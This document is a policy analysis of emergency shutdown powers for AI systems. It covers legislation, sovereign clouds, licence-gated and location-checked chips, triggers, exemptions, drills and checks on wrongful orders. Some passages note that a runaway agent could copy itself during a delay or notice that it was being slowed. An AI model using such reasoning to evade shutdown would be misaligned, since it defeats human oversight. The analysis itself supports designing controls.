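### Who must obey, and what stops

An order to the developer reaches furthest when the model is closed and hardly at all when the weights are public. An article carried by the Office of Rep. Lieu reports that his AI Kill Switch Act would not affect open-weight models as written, although his side did not rule out adding them to an alert system later. An order to a cloud operator would at least stop the copies on that operator's machines. A law could therefore name several companies in sequence, so that the cloud operator must act if the developer has not done so within, say, an hour.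 But every company named would have to keep staff and equipment ready for an order that may never come.

Orders limited to a government's own territory are easier to enforce but don't cover machines abroad. Orders based on a company's nationality can stop those machines, but the host country may issue a contrary order. One compromise would bind companies wherever they operate but give the host government a few hours to object before machines on its soil are shut down. This would avoid some diplomatic disputes, but a fast-moving AI agent could use those hours to copy itself.

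The target matters as much as the addressee:

| Target | Most useful against | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| One model | A system its developer has lost control of | All its users lose it, while outside copies keep running |
| One customer | Misuse through an account or rented machines | The customer may open another account |
| One facility | A system that nobody can or will stop remotely | Every tenant loses its machines |
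| Training above a size limit | A dangerous model that does not exist yet | Harmless large runs stop too, and existing models continue |

An order with a narrow target takes more preparation. A-Team Insight's *Why an AI 'Kill Switch' Is Harder Than It Sounds*, written for the financial industry, points out that operators can isolate one system only if they already know where it runs, which tools it can use and which services depend on it. Without that knowledge, officials may have to choose between leaving a dangerous system on and shutting down many harmless ones with it. Instructions the model has already sent may also remain queued in other companies' software after it stops. A well-drafted order would cover those instructions and the credentials the model uses, as well as the model itself.

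### The three-country example under other designs

In the three-country example, A's order to its own firms stops 88 of the 100 units of compute. That figure changes if someone else runs the 24 units that A's firms manage in B, or if other governments act too.

| Design | Stopped in A | Stopped in B | Stopped in C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A orders its firms to stop everywhere | 60 | 24 | 4 | 88 |
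| A gives the same order after B's 24 units move to an independent sovereign cloud | 60 | 0 | 4 | 64 |
| A and B each order a stop on their own territory | 60 | 30 | 4 | 94 |
| All three countries order a stop on their own territory | 60 | 30 | 10 | 100 |

A *sovereign cloud* is a cloud service designed to stay under a country's or region's control, even if a foreign government wants to switch it off. In the second row, A's order no longer stops anything in B. In the third, the two governments together stop more than A could alone, because B's order also binds B's local firms. Neither government has to claim authority abroad, so this design also avoids the legal conflict. The 4 units in C stop in every row, but in the first three only because they depend on A's identity service.

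The sovereign cloud also leaves more room for displaced work. If every unit is normally 70 per cent busy, the 36 units still running in the second row can absorb about 11 units' worth of work. The 12 units left running after the original order can absorb less than 4.

These totals count machines, so they don't show whether an order stops the dangerous system. Suppose a runaway agent occupies one of C's six independent units. A and B could order 94 units shut down and still not reach the agent. The totals also assume that every government agrees, that companies obey at once and that nothing restarts.

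Moving the 24 units to a sovereign cloud protects B from an unjustified order by A, but it also means A can't order those units to stop when it has good reason to. B's government can make up most of the lost reach if it has its own shutdown power and is willing to use it. If there is an 80 per cent chance that B would stop those units at A's request, the expected number of units stopped is 64 + 0.8 × 24, or about 83. A would still have to persuade B, which takes time.

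### How independent sovereign clouds are

Whether A's order would stop at 64 depends on how independent the sovereign cloud is. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) distinguishes legal sovereignty, which concerns jurisdiction and ownership, from operational sovereignty, the practical ability to see what a system is doing and act on it. A cloud can have either without the other. Stark and Wilkie give a more detailed test, which includes who can sign in as an administrator, who holds the encryption keys and who directs recovery in a crisis.

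AWS's European Sovereign Cloud, which opened in January 2026 with its first region in the German state of Brandenburg, is designed to operate independently. AWS says it is physically and logically separate from AWS's other regions and has its own identity and billing systems. Staff living in the EU run it. According to AWS, it could continue indefinitely if it lost its connection to the rest of the world, and its staff would have a copy of the source code they need to maintain it. There seems to have been no public test in which it ran for weeks without outside help.

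Its legal independence is weaker because Amazon owns the German companies that operate it, so the US government could order Amazon to make them shut it down. The German managers might refuse, arguing that German law protects their customers. They would be in a better position to refuse than the managers of an ordinary AWS region, because engineers in Seattle should not be able to switch off the machines themselves. But Amazon could try to replace the managers, and a court might take weeks to decide whether it had the right to.

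In April 2025, Microsoft promised to fight in court any government order to suspend its European cloud operations, and to keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland. This doesn't guarantee that Microsoft would win, or that it would keep the service running in the meantime. That June, Microsoft France's legal director told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee French data would never go to American authorities without French consent. His answer concerned data, but a shutdown order raises the same legal problem, because the American parent company has to obey American law.

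France's SecNumCloud certification limits any single shareholder based outside the EU to 24 per cent of a provider, and all such shareholders together to 39 per cent, so a cloud owned by Amazon cannot qualify. S3NS, a company controlled by the French defence group Thales, obtained the certification in December 2025 for a cloud that runs Google's software. The US government has no claim over S3NS through ownership, but it could forbid Google to supply updates. The machines would keep working at first, then gradually become less secure and harder to repair.

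| Who runs B's 24 units | Effect of A's order on the first day | Effect after some months |
|---|---|---|
| A's firm, as part of its ordinary cloud | All 24 stop | All 24 stay off |
| A's firm owns the cloud, but staff in B run it separately | Depends on whether the local staff obey | Depends on the courts and on who controls the subsidiary |
| B's firm, using software from A | None stop | Some may fail if A blocks updates |
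| B's firm, using software it can maintain itself | None stop | None stop, but A may block new chips |

Governments are beginning to consider such differences when they buy cloud services. The European Commission's Cloud Sovereignty Framework sets eight objectives, including legal, operational and supply-chain independence, and the Commission considers how well providers meet them when awarding contracts. Stark and Wilkie find that most such frameworks suit normal conditions better than a crisis, because they seldom specify who may move services or approve emergency access when a provider becomes unavailable. Britain has been slower, and the House of Commons voted by 255 to 77 on 16 June against requiring a digital sovereignty strategy, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

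A sovereign cloud protects a country's access to machines better than its access to a particular model. If a sovereign cloud had hosted Fable 5 in June, Anthropic would presumably still have asked the operator to withdraw it. The operator might have been technically able to refuse, but it probably would have had no contractual right to. Countries also need to have the machines before an emergency, because a large training run is hard to move.

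### Switches built into chips

A government with influence over chip designers could bypass a sovereign cloud. If A's firms had designed every chip in the three countries and each chip needed A's permission to run, A could stop all 100 units without asking B or C.

A chip with a renewable licence would do calculations only while it had permission. In one design that Ansari describes, the chip generates a random number and sends it to a licensing authority, which signs it with a secret key. The chip checks the signature against a matching public key fixed in its circuits and then receives an allowance of computation. When the allowance runs out, small security blocks spread over the chip disrupt its work. A chip might have 10,000 of these blocks with up to 40,000 transistors each, which in total is at most half a per cent of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100. Ansari doubts that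 blocks this small leave enough room for protection against physical attacks.

In a milder version, an unlicensed chip slows to 1 per cent of its normal performance. Intel has sold processors with features that customers pay to unlock, so part of the idea has already been used commercially.

How quickly a chip stops when its licence isn't renewed depends on how long the licence lasts. If licences last a week and renewals are spread evenly over that week, refusing them stops half the chips within three and a half days and the rest within seven. Hourly licences would stop all the chips within an hour, but a two-hour fault in the licensing service would also stop every chip in harmless use. The AWS failure of October 2025 spread through a similar system of temporary leases.

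A location check limits how far away a chip can be by timing its reply to a challenge from a trusted server. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply that takes 5 milliseconds can have covered at most 1,500 kilometres there and back, so the chip must be within 750 kilometres of the server. A smuggler can't make the chip seem closer than it is, because the reply can be delayed but not sped up beyond that limit. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers could run these checks worldwide for less than $1 million over several years. The checks don't shut down chips by themselves, but officials could use them to identify which chips a territorial order covers.

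Remote disablement combines these tools with a decision by someone far away. The authority might refuse to renew a chip's licence because of what it is running or because it has turned up in the wrong country. In his April 2026 taxonomy, Ansari rates how close each mechanism is to use:

| Mechanism | Rating |
|---|---|
| Location checks in software | Near-term |
| Location checks in tamper-resistant hardware | Requires research and development |
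| Renewable licences using existing commercial security features | Near-term |
| Renewable licences that can resist a hostile government | Requires research and development |
| Off-switches built into chips | Requires research and development |
| Remote disablement | Requires research and development; politically speculative |
| Large training runs that need several parties' cryptographic approval | Speculative |

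The near-term mechanisms still need engineering work. "Speculative" means there is no clear way to build a mechanism or, for the politics of remote disablement, to get other countries to accept it. Ansari cites an estimate that chips with built-in controls would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread. On that estimate, if a programme began in 2026, the chips would become widespread between about 2031 and 2034, though older chips would still lack the controls.

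### The Chip Security Act

Congress is much closer to requiring anti-smuggling measures than off-switches. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act 42–0 in March 2026. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that the committee's version does not require companies to install location tracking or a way to disable chips remotely. The commerce secretary could also waive some of the bill's rules to protect American competitiveness.

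According to text quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), location checks are one way to meet the bill's requirement and periodic on-site audits are another, and the Commerce Department would have up to a year to impose a mechanism. Some supporters make the bill sound stricter than this. In a statement from the House Foreign Affairs Committee, the chairman of the House's China committee says it advances the administration's plans by "implementing location verification". Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that smugglers could move chips before a scheduled audit. Nuclear inspectors use short-notice visits for the same reason.

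The chip industry has given conflicting accounts of whether chips can be tracked. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the Semiconductor Industry Association called proposed tracking mandates "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia, a member of the association, told him privately that it could carry them out. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests to confirm his account.

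By July, the bill was due to go into the Senate's annual defence bill (Office of Senator Banks, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). In early December, the last lawmaker whose approval it needed agreed to include it in the final defence package (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). The package had not yet become law, but Congress has passed one every year for half a century. If the committee's approach survives, officials will know more about where exported chips are but will have no new way to turn them off.

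### Whether a switch is itself a weakness

Nvidia's main objection to building off-switches into chips is that hackers and hostile actors could use them too. Its chief security officer, David Reber, made this argument in August 2025, citing the Clipper chip, an encryption chip with government access that the United States promoted in 1993. A researcher found a serious flaw in it the following year. Reber also rejected comparisons with phones that their owners can lock remotely, because the owner chooses to use that feature.

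Nvidia has a commercial interest in this argument, since buyers may avoid a chip that Washington can disable. Chinese regulators had summoned the company a few days earlier over alleged back doors in its H20 chip. But the security problem is real, because a single key that could stop every Nvidia chip would be an extremely valuable target for thieves.

Some chip designs limit the harm a thief can do with a stolen key. With the right key, a thief can shut down chips that obey a remote stop command. If the chips instead stop unless their licence is renewed, the thief can only keep them running, which is less harmful in most circumstances. An attacker could still shut them down by blocking renewals, so the licensing service would need backups in several places.

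Existing chips also carry this risk. Nvidia's H100 has secret keys fixed at manufacture and checks that its internal software carries a valid signature, so someone who stole Nvidia's signing keys might be able to do serious damage today. A required off-switch would still add to the danger by giving attackers a ready-made way to stop the chips.

Ansari argues that imperfect protection is enough if it makes cheating more expensive than compliance for businesses and criminals. A government with a specialised laboratory could probably defeat the controls on individual chips, but it would struggle to alter thousands without leaving evidence for inspectors. He considers a back door inserted during design or manufacture a more serious threat, because it could affect every chip in a production run. On this evidence, location checks seem worth developing. A worldwide off-switch controlled by one government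 is much harder to justify, because it would have the largest possible reach and be the most attractive target for theft.

### When officials may act, and how far

An incident trigger, like the one in the AI Kill Switch Act, gives officials firmer evidence but makes them wait. The bill gives companies up to 15 days to report an incident, so the emergency may be over before officials can act. According to Broadband Breakfast, Lieu is drafting a separate bill on testing, auditing and disclosure, which might give officials information earlier.

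The British data-centre amendment has an intermediate trigger. The June text in the UK Parliament's *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026) requires reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system has helped compromise a network and that this poses a catastrophic risk. The minister would need evidence of a compromise, but not of deaths or other large-scale harm.

Acting on a credible risk is faster but causes more false alarms. Suppose officials receive 100 serious warnings a year, and two are real. Their investigation identifies 90 per cent of real emergencies but mistakes 5 per cent of false warnings for real ones. They would order about 1.8 justified shutdowns a year and 4.9 unjustified ones, so nearly three-quarters of the shutdowns would be mistakes even though the investigation was fairly accurate. A training-size threshold avoids such judgements but would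 stop many large models that are harmless.

Graduated measures make it easier to justify acting early, because officials can take a cheaper step on weaker evidence. Suppose a model earns $50 billion a year and an emergency would cause $10 billion in damage. A three-day shutdown would cost about $411 million in revenue and prevent all the damage. Slowing the model would cost a tenth as much and prevent half the damage. On these numbers, slowing the model is worthwhile once the chance of a real emergency exceeds about 0.8 per cent, and a full shutdown is better above about 7.4 per cent.

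Lost revenue understates the cost of a false AI shutdown, because customers lose work too. No one has published a measurement of customers' losses, but a software accident in July 2024 gives some idea of the scale. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated the direct losses of Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. An AI shutdown might be cheaper to reverse, since a developer can restore its model centrally, whereas technicians had to repair many of the crashed computers by hand.

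Graduated measures are a poor choice against a system that is copying itself. Running it at a tenth of its normal speed might only delay the copying, and would warn a capable agent that someone had noticed.

### Ending an order

The AI Kill Switch Act sets no deadline for lifting an order and no test for when a system is safe to restart. A company could ask a court to intervene, but otherwise it would have to wait for the government to change its mind, as Anthropic did for 18 days in June.

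A short time limit would make officials justify the order again. For example, the order could lapse after 72 hours unless they produced written evidence for renewing it. The main danger is that a company might then restart a system before anyone understood what had gone wrong. A law could reduce this danger by allowing several renewals but requiring more evidence each time.

The British amendment, by contrast, would require a data centre to meet safety conditions before reopening. This is sensible for a site with one tenant, but the operator of a shared building may have no way to fix a tenant's model. A bank in the same building should not have to wait for the AI developer to finish its investigation. A better restart test would apply to each system separately and let unaffected tenants return first.

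Staff should also restart the dangerous system in stages. They could start it at low capacity, with new credentials and close monitoring. They could also check queued tasks before releasing them, since the system might otherwise carry out the same instructions that caused the emergency.

### Exemptions and drills

Lawmakers can protect hospitals and other critical services by exempting them from an order or by preparing substitutes. An exemption works best when the order is meant to stop misuse by people other than the exempt users. In its second letter in June, the Commerce Department let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again while others remained cut off. If exempt services make 5 per cent of a model's requests, an order that blocks everyone else can still stop most misuse. But attackers would then have a strong reason to steal an exempt user's account.

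An exemption from a shutdown order is much more dangerous when the model itself is out of control. Keeping one copy running for a hospital might leave the model a machine on which to continue operating. The hospital instead needs a different model or an older version, and staff who have tested it.

Regular drills would show whether a backup works. The British amendment would require drills and secure channels for the minister's instructions. Without secure channels, a criminal could close a data centre with a single forged order.

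An AI company could practise a shutdown without disrupting all its users by stopping one region for ten minutes every three months. Each region tested this way would lose 40 minutes of service a year, or less than 0.01 per cent of the year. Netflix has for years done something similar, using a program called Chaos Monkey to switch off some of its own servers at random so that engineers learn whether the service keeps running. A regional drill would not fully test a worldwide shutdown, but it would show whether engineers could obey an order and restore the service afterwards.

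The American bill does not require companies to rehearse a shutdown. Its timetable is also awkward, because officials would have 90 days to make the shutdown mechanism compulsory but 180 days to publish voluntary standards for a shutdown.

### Wrongful orders and safeguards

Adam Thierer told Reason that the government's proposed power is "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" or to create unexpected problems. He also fears that companies would meet the minimum legal standard and stop competing on safety. He gave no example of officials abusing an AI shutdown power, but governments have hardly used one.

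The bill's wording leaves room for abuse. The text on the U.S. House of Representatives website requires companies to be able to suspend any user whom the secretary identifies as posing a risk of breaking the law or the service's terms, and an emergency order can include such a suspension. A dishonest official might use a real incident as an excuse to cut off a critic or a political organisation. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident, but a court might not rule on whether it was until after an election or a protest had passed. The bill would also exempt companies' confidential submissions from freedom-of-information laws, which would protect trade secrets but make abuse harder to expose.

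A large developer might also capture the shutdown power for commercial advantage, persuading officials to treat a competitor's fault as an emergency and its own as routine maintenance. Ansari warns that central control over compute could favour established companies and suppress academic or open-source work. Publishing the reasons for each order would make unequal treatment easier to spot, though officials might have to withhold technical details that would help attackers.

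India's internet shutdowns show the risk of relying on courts and time limits alone. In January 2020, in a case about Kashmir, the Supreme Court ruled that the government must publish its shutdown orders and could not suspend internet services indefinitely. New rules then limited each order to 15 days. But the court did not restore service itself, and fast mobile internet did not return throughout Kashmir until February 2021. The campaign group Access Now counted 84 shutdowns in India in 2024. Officials can get around a 15-day limit by issuing another order, so renewals need a more independent check than the government's own approval.

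Under US surveillance law, the attorney general can authorise some kinds of surveillance in an emergency before going to a judge, but must apply to a special court within seven days. If the court refuses, the surveillance has to stop. A shutdown law could likewise let officials act immediately but cancel the order unless a judge approved it within 48 hours. The judge would need independent technical advisers, because otherwise only the government and the company would understand the evidence.

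Requiring two officials to agree would prevent many unjustified shutdowns. If two departments judged each of the 100 warnings in the example independently and with the same accuracy, unjustified shutdowns would fall from 4.9 to about 0.2 a year, while justified ones would fall only from 1.8 to 1.6. In practice the departments would share much of their evidence, so the benefit would be smaller. Agreement also takes time, and the law would have to specify what happens if one official cannot be reached. Ansari identifies the same unsolved problem in proposals for chips that need several governments' approval.

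The British amendment adds a remedy after a shutdown. The minister could act first and explain the decision to the operator afterwards, but would have to report to Parliament within seven days of ordering the shutdown. If officials had closed premises or turned systems off to enforce the rules, the High Court could cancel the requirements or order compensation. Possible compensation might encourage companies to obey quickly and challenge the order later. It might also make a minister hesitate, since closing a large data centre for a day by mistake could be very expensive.
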